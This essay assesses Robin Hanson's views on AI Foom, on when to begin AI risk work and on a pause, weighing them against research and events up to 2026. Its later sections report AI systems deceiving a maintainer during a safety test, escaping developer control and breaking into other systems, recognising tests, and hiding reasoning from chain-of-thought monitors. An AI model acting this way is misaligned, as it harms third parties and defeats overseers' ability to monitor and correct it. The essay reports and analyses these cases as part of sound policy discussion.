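Intelligence may still consist of a great many tools. A trained language model could contain thousands of specialised mechanisms, much like Hanson's 100,000 lines of code. But he told AI Impacts that evolution took a long time to find the brain's code, and that no easy learning algorithm would find it outside the environment in which it evolved. Training on human text has produced a surprising number of the tools, without anyone writing them one by one or building an artificial cockroach first. Computing power was not enough by itself,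 as Hanson said, but it contributed far more than his examples suggested.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the architecture test Hanson had proposed. The researchers changed parts of small language models and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same accuracy. A new method that needs a tenth of the computation is a 10-fold gain.

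Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. The main exception was the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, which relates all the parts of a passage to one another at once. This move gave a gain of about 8-fold at the lowest accuracy compared and 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the gain was 77-fold at the amounts of computation used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and 352-fold at those used in 2023.

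By these estimates, a better architecture did improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100, and eventually more. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The Transformer contributed 72 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which counts every tenfold gain equally. They concluded that algorithmic progress had been more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. Progress in this account is much lumpier than in Hanson's locomotive example.

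The largest figures are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and are sensitive to small errors in the measured trend. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so the comparison may overstate the Transformer's advantage. Still, the gains of 8 and 29 were measured in the experiments, and even 29 is well above the 10 percent that would have been consistent with Hanson's view.

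The Transformer nevertheless did not give one group the sudden hundredfold advantage that Hanson had described. Its inventors published it, and its advantage grew only as developers spent more on computation. One very large advance in algorithms could therefore produce fairly smooth progress in abilities. Hanson had noticed something similar with AlphaGo. He recalled a blog post which found that AlphaGo's skill was off the trend by date but on the trend after adjusting for computing power.

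### The 2023 comparison with Yudkowsky

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) checks both men's predictions against later events. The reviewer went through about 700 pages of their debate, written between 2008 and 2013, and picked out claims on which there was strong evidence by 2023. For each claim, the reviewer asked whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

Yudkowsky won the argument about Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand. Hanson had thought it promising, but modern AI doesn't use it. Yudkowsky also did better on whether AI would come before brain emulations, though both men had been very uncertain about dates. Hanson won on whether AI systems would be able to share what they had learned, and on whether improvements to one project would help others. He also won on computing power, where Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps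 even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

The reviewer left two further disputes undecided. One was whether AI would need the knowledge that humans have accumulated, as language models do and AlphaGo Zero did not. The other was whether simple architectures would work across many domains. They do, but the reviewer found no clear prediction of this by Yudkowsky in the debate. Overall, the reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better.

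That verdict depends on a handful of predictions and on how one reads them. The reviewer admitted that he or she had skimmed parts of the debate and may have missed some claims. One commenter would have given the point about shared knowledge to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new language model from scratch. Another thought Yudkowsky was clearly ahead on general architectures and Hanson on the importance of computing power and large investments, which seems the fairest division. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the most valuable algorithm they studied owed much of its value to computing power, which makes it harder to judge the dispute over algorithms and computing power.

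### When AI does the research

None of this settles whether AI could improve itself fast enough for Foom, because until recently people did almost all AI research. AI is starting to do more of it. Clark's July 2026 newsletter, for example, covers Fable's work on GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, past progress may be a poor guide to how fast AI will improve.

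Access to chips may limit what automated AI researchers can achieve. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements look modest in small experiments and yield large gains only with a great deal of computation, so an automated researcher would still need chips to discover and benefit from them. But their study stops at 2023 and leaves out the training methods behind reasoning models. An automated researcher might also find an improvement as large as the Transformer, and the researcher's owner might keep it secret.

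In July, Epoch AI saw little evidence that models learn from experience when they play a complex board game repeatedly. In the same newsletter, it summarised an argument by JS Denain and Anson Ho that forecasts of a rapid transformation through automated research often neglect how hard the resulting technologies would be to build. Both points count against an imminent Foom, though neither rules one out later. If AI research were already speeding itself up, the record on Epoch's index should begin to curve upward. The November scores are consistent with the start of such a curve, but they also fall within the range Epoch expected from a straight line.

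## Was 2019 too early to work on AI risk?

Hanson thought 2019 was too early for nearly everyone to work on AI risk. He expected AI to become a large part of the world and eventually to deserve a lot of effort, but he told AI Impacts that most of this effort would achieve more later. His argument has four premises.

1. People who work on the problem later will know more. In 2019 nobody knew how advanced AI would be designed, who would sell it or on what terms.
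2. Resources that people save now will grow, so there will be more to spend later.
3. Useful safety work needs concrete designs. Engineers check a nuclear plant by going through a particular plan and asking what would happen if this pipe burst or that strut broke. They can't do this with a vague idea of a plant.
4. Most problems show themselves on a small scale first. Car crashes are frequent and local, so people could study real crashes before deciding how to prevent them.

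Most of the work should therefore wait unless AI is an exception. Hanson accepted that exceptions exist. For example, two countries may do well to sign a treaty about a weapon before either has built it. But he doubted that AI would bring many problems of this kind.

Besides Foom, Hanson had come across one other argument for special concern, in a post by Christiano. Hanson read it as saying that more intelligent agents worsen what economists call the agency problem, in which people hired to act for others serve themselves instead. He replied that economists' research doesn't find that smarter agents make the problem worse. By his account, Christiano then said he hadn't been describing an agency problem.

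When Bergal made the case for field-building, Hanson compared it to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. Even if they had somehow foreseen these problems, he argued, they could have done almost nothing about them. He said people should build a field only just before they need it, and that being wrong about the timing by a factor of ten would be "crazy".

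The comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question of how far away the problem is. In 1940, a physicist asked about nuclear war would have had plenty to work on.

Hanson wanted some people to work on AI risk, because somebody has to keep asking whether it's time for more people to start. He thought that 10 people might be enough and that 100 probably would be. He also suggested a system for tracking progress, so that everyone else would know when to start.

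### The 20-year condition

Bergal suggested that if human-level AI were only 20 years away, it might resemble the AI of 2019, and researchers could already do useful work on it. Her examples included interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) and Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification. In Christiano's method, a person uses several copies of a trusted AI to answer questions that are too hard for one copy, and researchers then train a new AI to give the team's answers by itself. They repeat the process with the new AI, so that each system helps check a slightly smarter successor, even if nobody understands the successor's inner workings.

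Hanson had no objection to this work if present techniques had a good chance of producing broad human-level AI within 20 years, but he doubted that they did. His advice therefore depended on his forecast. If building a research field takes 20 years, people can wait 80 years to begin if AI is a century away, but they have to begin at once if it is 20 years away. The argument about savings also depends on the forecast. At a return of 5 percent a year, money grows about 130-fold in a century, but only 2.7-fold in 20 years and 1.4-fold in seven.

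Someone could therefore accept all four premises in 2019 and still start work immediately. Shah had good reason to do so because he expected AGI far sooner than Hanson, who had good reason to wait.

Forecasts available in 2026 come much closer to meeting Hanson's condition. Even the LEAP panel, which uses a demanding definition and has a median forecast of about 2050, leaves a real chance of such AI by 2039, 20 years after the interview. The leading systems are also still large neural networks, though developers have added important training methods since 2019. By Hanson's reasoning, anyone who shares these forecasts should conclude that it is time to build the field.

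### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes agreed that there would be more safety work to do once people were building human-level AI, but he denied that there was little to do before then. In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, he said he could list dozens of problems on which researchers were already making progress. For example, someone has to specify what it means for an AI to keep its impact small or follow social norms, precisely enough to give engineers a target. Byrnes didn't expect such problems to become much easier as AI advanced.

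He next argued that today's research determines which kind of AI people eventually build, and that some kinds may be much harder to control than others. While a line of research is still decades from success, the world can fairly easily choose another if someone shows that it is dangerous, but it is probably too late once working code is on the internet.

Byrnes also argued that people can see a fault without knowing how to fix it. He imagined AI developing gradually over a decade or two, with accidents getting worse each year. After each accident, people would try new remedies, but these would either fail or make the AI less useful, and the experiments would continue. If building human-level AI takes *N* years and making it safe takes *N* + 5, gradual progress doesn't prevent disaster. This is a serious challenge to Hanson, who relied on problems becoming visible in time and said much less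 about how long it would take to solve them.

### Did the warnings come early?

Hanson said he would count it as a warning if AI got out of control in applications that matter. He was speaking on *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The host, Gus Docker, pointed out that AI systems had already misbehaved on a small scale. For instance, a game-playing AI told to run as far as possible might run in circles. Hanson answered that people take little care over video games because little is at stake, just as they protect banks better than games. Docker worried that by the time AI got out of control in important applications, it might be very late.

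AI met Hanson's standard in 2026. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute had switched off some safeguards for the test, and said that no harm resulted. In replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was real and unrelated to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks, according to the institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

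OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

So far, this fits Hanson's fourth premise. The failures were real but much smaller than a catastrophe, and at least one developer stopped work and changed its procedures. But the public didn't always learn of them promptly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote that AI agents had escaped OpenAI's control in May and were breaking into other companies' systems by July. By their account, OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August the events turned out to be much worse than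 its first announcements had implied. They are committed opponents of building superhuman AI, so their description may be unsympathetic. Still, a two-month delay matters because Hanson's argument relies on people noticing problems and responding to them.

### Were they enough to fix the problems?

The evidence since then favours Byrnes. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often when the UK institute replayed its scenario, which looks like a fix. But their outputs also included more statements that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over outside tests.

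One of the main ways to supervise an AI model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and no other method can yet fully replace this. In December the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what the reasoning reveals when they are asked to.

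Progress on interpretability is also incomplete. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that fully explaining neural networks had proved difficult, and that Anthropic's team was shifting from that goal to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as saying "we do not yet have a plan" to align superintelligence.

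This shows that visible problems can outlast the first attempts to solve them, but not that a larger effort in 2019 would have solved them. Nobody can observe what would have happened if ten times as many people had worked on AI safety that year, or if only Hanson's hundred had.

### Did work begun before 2020 prove useful?

The best example of useful early work is learning from human preferences. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the researchers trained the AI to behave in ways that model predicted people would prefer. OpenAI later used this method to help turn raw language models, which only continue text, into assistants such as ChatGPT.

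In the LessWrong thread *What are reasonable AI fears*, a reader commenting on an essay by Hanson thought GPT-4 was clearly aligned compared with reports of the raw model. This was only an impression from using a chatbot, and the reader admitted that the model might be deceiving people. But the method used to train the raw model further certainly made AI more willing to do what users ask, and its inventors developed it years before any chatbot was capable enough to be worth controlling.

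Hanson could fairly say that this example partly supports his view, because the researchers worked with real systems, in simple games and simulations, and he told AI Impacts that it was fine to work on concrete problems people already faced. The method also made chatbots much easier to sell, which probably sped up the race to build stronger ones. Without it, AI might have been less obedient but also less advanced, and nobody can say which effect was larger.

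His first premise holds up well. Researchers in 2019 could hardly have studied how to monitor written reasoning, because the models that depend on it didn't exist. But his hundred people could not have become thousands as soon as those models appeared. Researchers need time to learn a subject, which is the main reason for field-building, and money saved for later can't make up for lost time.

The savings could have grown very well. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, recalled that people worried about AI safety had given him investment advice such as "buy Nvidia", which paid off. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Hanson proposed committing money to a fund now, in case it was hard to persuade people later. This is a sensible way to wait, but somebody would still have to convince donors early that AI was dangerous, and Hanson had misgivings about doing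 that.

### Attention and false alarms

Hanson was less troubled by the number of researchers than by how much attention AI risk took from other subjects. Few people think seriously about the long-term future, and he believed far too many of them were focused on this one scenario. He wanted people to divide their effort roughly according to how likely each scenario was, with some extra for those with extreme consequences. He imagined a book with one chapter out of 20 on AI risk.

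Byrnes wondered what the other 19 chapters would be about. He thought that either technology stops advancing forever or AI becomes central to everything that follows. A reader replied that Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks* was such a book, with one chapter on AI among about 20 on major dangers. Bergal told Hanson that many of the people AI Impacts had spoken to agreed with his complaint, but according to a correction in the transcript, the remark came from private conversations, not the interviews.

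Hanson's rule for dividing attention also depends on when human-level AI is forecast to arrive. If it has a good chance of arriving by 2050, it deserves much more than a twentieth of the attention. We can't know what the people drawn to AI risk would otherwise have discovered about other futures.

He also feared that early alarms would discredit later ones. Enthusiasts had been announcing for 50 years that it was time to colonise space, and he thought the public had learned to ignore them. An expert who says a pipe *will* break soon loses credibility if it holds, unlike one who says only that it *could* break. Long asked how safety researchers could make clear that they were talking about a small chance. Hanson said it would be easier if there were only 100 experts, without 100,000 fans shouting alongside them. Byrnes replied that in nearly everything he read, people were careful to say that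 nobody knew when AI would arrive, though he admitted that many in the field privately expected it within 10 or 20 years.

There is some evidence for Hanson's fear. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, making a backlash inevitable. He thought that by 2025 and 2026 many political decisions were driven by AI's opportunities rather than its risks. Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that the constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse when AI was already causing other harms. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

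But by then many people were listening. Smith reported that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, his announcement drew 170 million views. Views don't measure belief, but AP-NORC found in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that most American adults wanted AI to develop more slowly. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. Even Trump announced an AI task force three weeks after the "hoax" remark, and in November he said he didn't mind guardrails, though he still opposed robust regulation.

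Early alarms may therefore have lost some credibility, but the public still listened to later ones. Hanson predicted a backlash from people who had lost patience after waiting decades for a danger that never came, whereas Amodei blamed the backlash he described on extreme language and political polarisation. It is also impossible to check how politicians would have reacted in 2025 if nobody had raised the alarm earlier.

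### From waiting to opposing a pause

Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* restated his case in June 2022. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, he wrote, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm might stop obeying its investors, but he argued that this would resemble a coup by human managers, which rarely threatens outsiders. Where outsiders could be hurt, liability insurance would cover them. He still couldn't see why anyone who rejected Foom would want to work on controlling AI right away.

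Hanson held the same view after ChatGPT's release. In *AI Risk Again*, from March 2023, he moved his comparison forward to the year 1500, when people could have done little to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. He expected the transition to an AI economy to last about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal problems. He also thought people could tolerate poor control of AI if it cost two or four times as much as poor control of human managers does.

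A month later, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson argued that developers and customers already have good reason to test AI for deception, because they usually suffer when it misbehaves. He was willing to extend liability law to cases where others would be harmed. The incidents of 2026 challenge this argument because outsiders were among those affected, and because tests are less informative when models recognise them.

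By this time Hanson was worrying less about wasted effort and more about regulation. He wrote in *AI Risk Again* that fear had kept nuclear power from reaching most of its potential for 70 years, and that he would rather continue with AI as before and work harder on control once serious problems were visible. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he feared that voters would stop AI, then the next big change, and so on until progress ended.

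His 2026 post *This Time Is Always Different* turns this worry into an argument against a pause. He wrote that regions that blocked big changes have on average done badly, so anyone who wants to block another needs concrete reasons to think it unusually dangerous. He knew of no committee that had held back a change until it seemed safe and then allowed it, because committees have typically kept blocking. He also argued that a global pause would require frighteningly large powers, and that people would learn little during it because most of what they know about AI comes from using it.

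The historical record is weaker evidence about a global pause than about a local one. When one region blocks a technology, its neighbours carry on with it, so people can see what the region has lost. If the whole world stopped, people would have no such comparison.

Hanson's claim about learning is also open to doubt. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposed that a single leading company stop its research on making AI more capable and move staff to alignment and products, then resume training if others didn't pause too. During the pause, its researchers could still learn from real systems by studying the company's existing models. OpenAI's pause in September lasted only 11 days, but the company resumed training with stricter containment. That is a small counterexample to Hanson's fear that pauses never end, though a company that loses money while it waits has a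 much stronger reason to restart than a government committee would.
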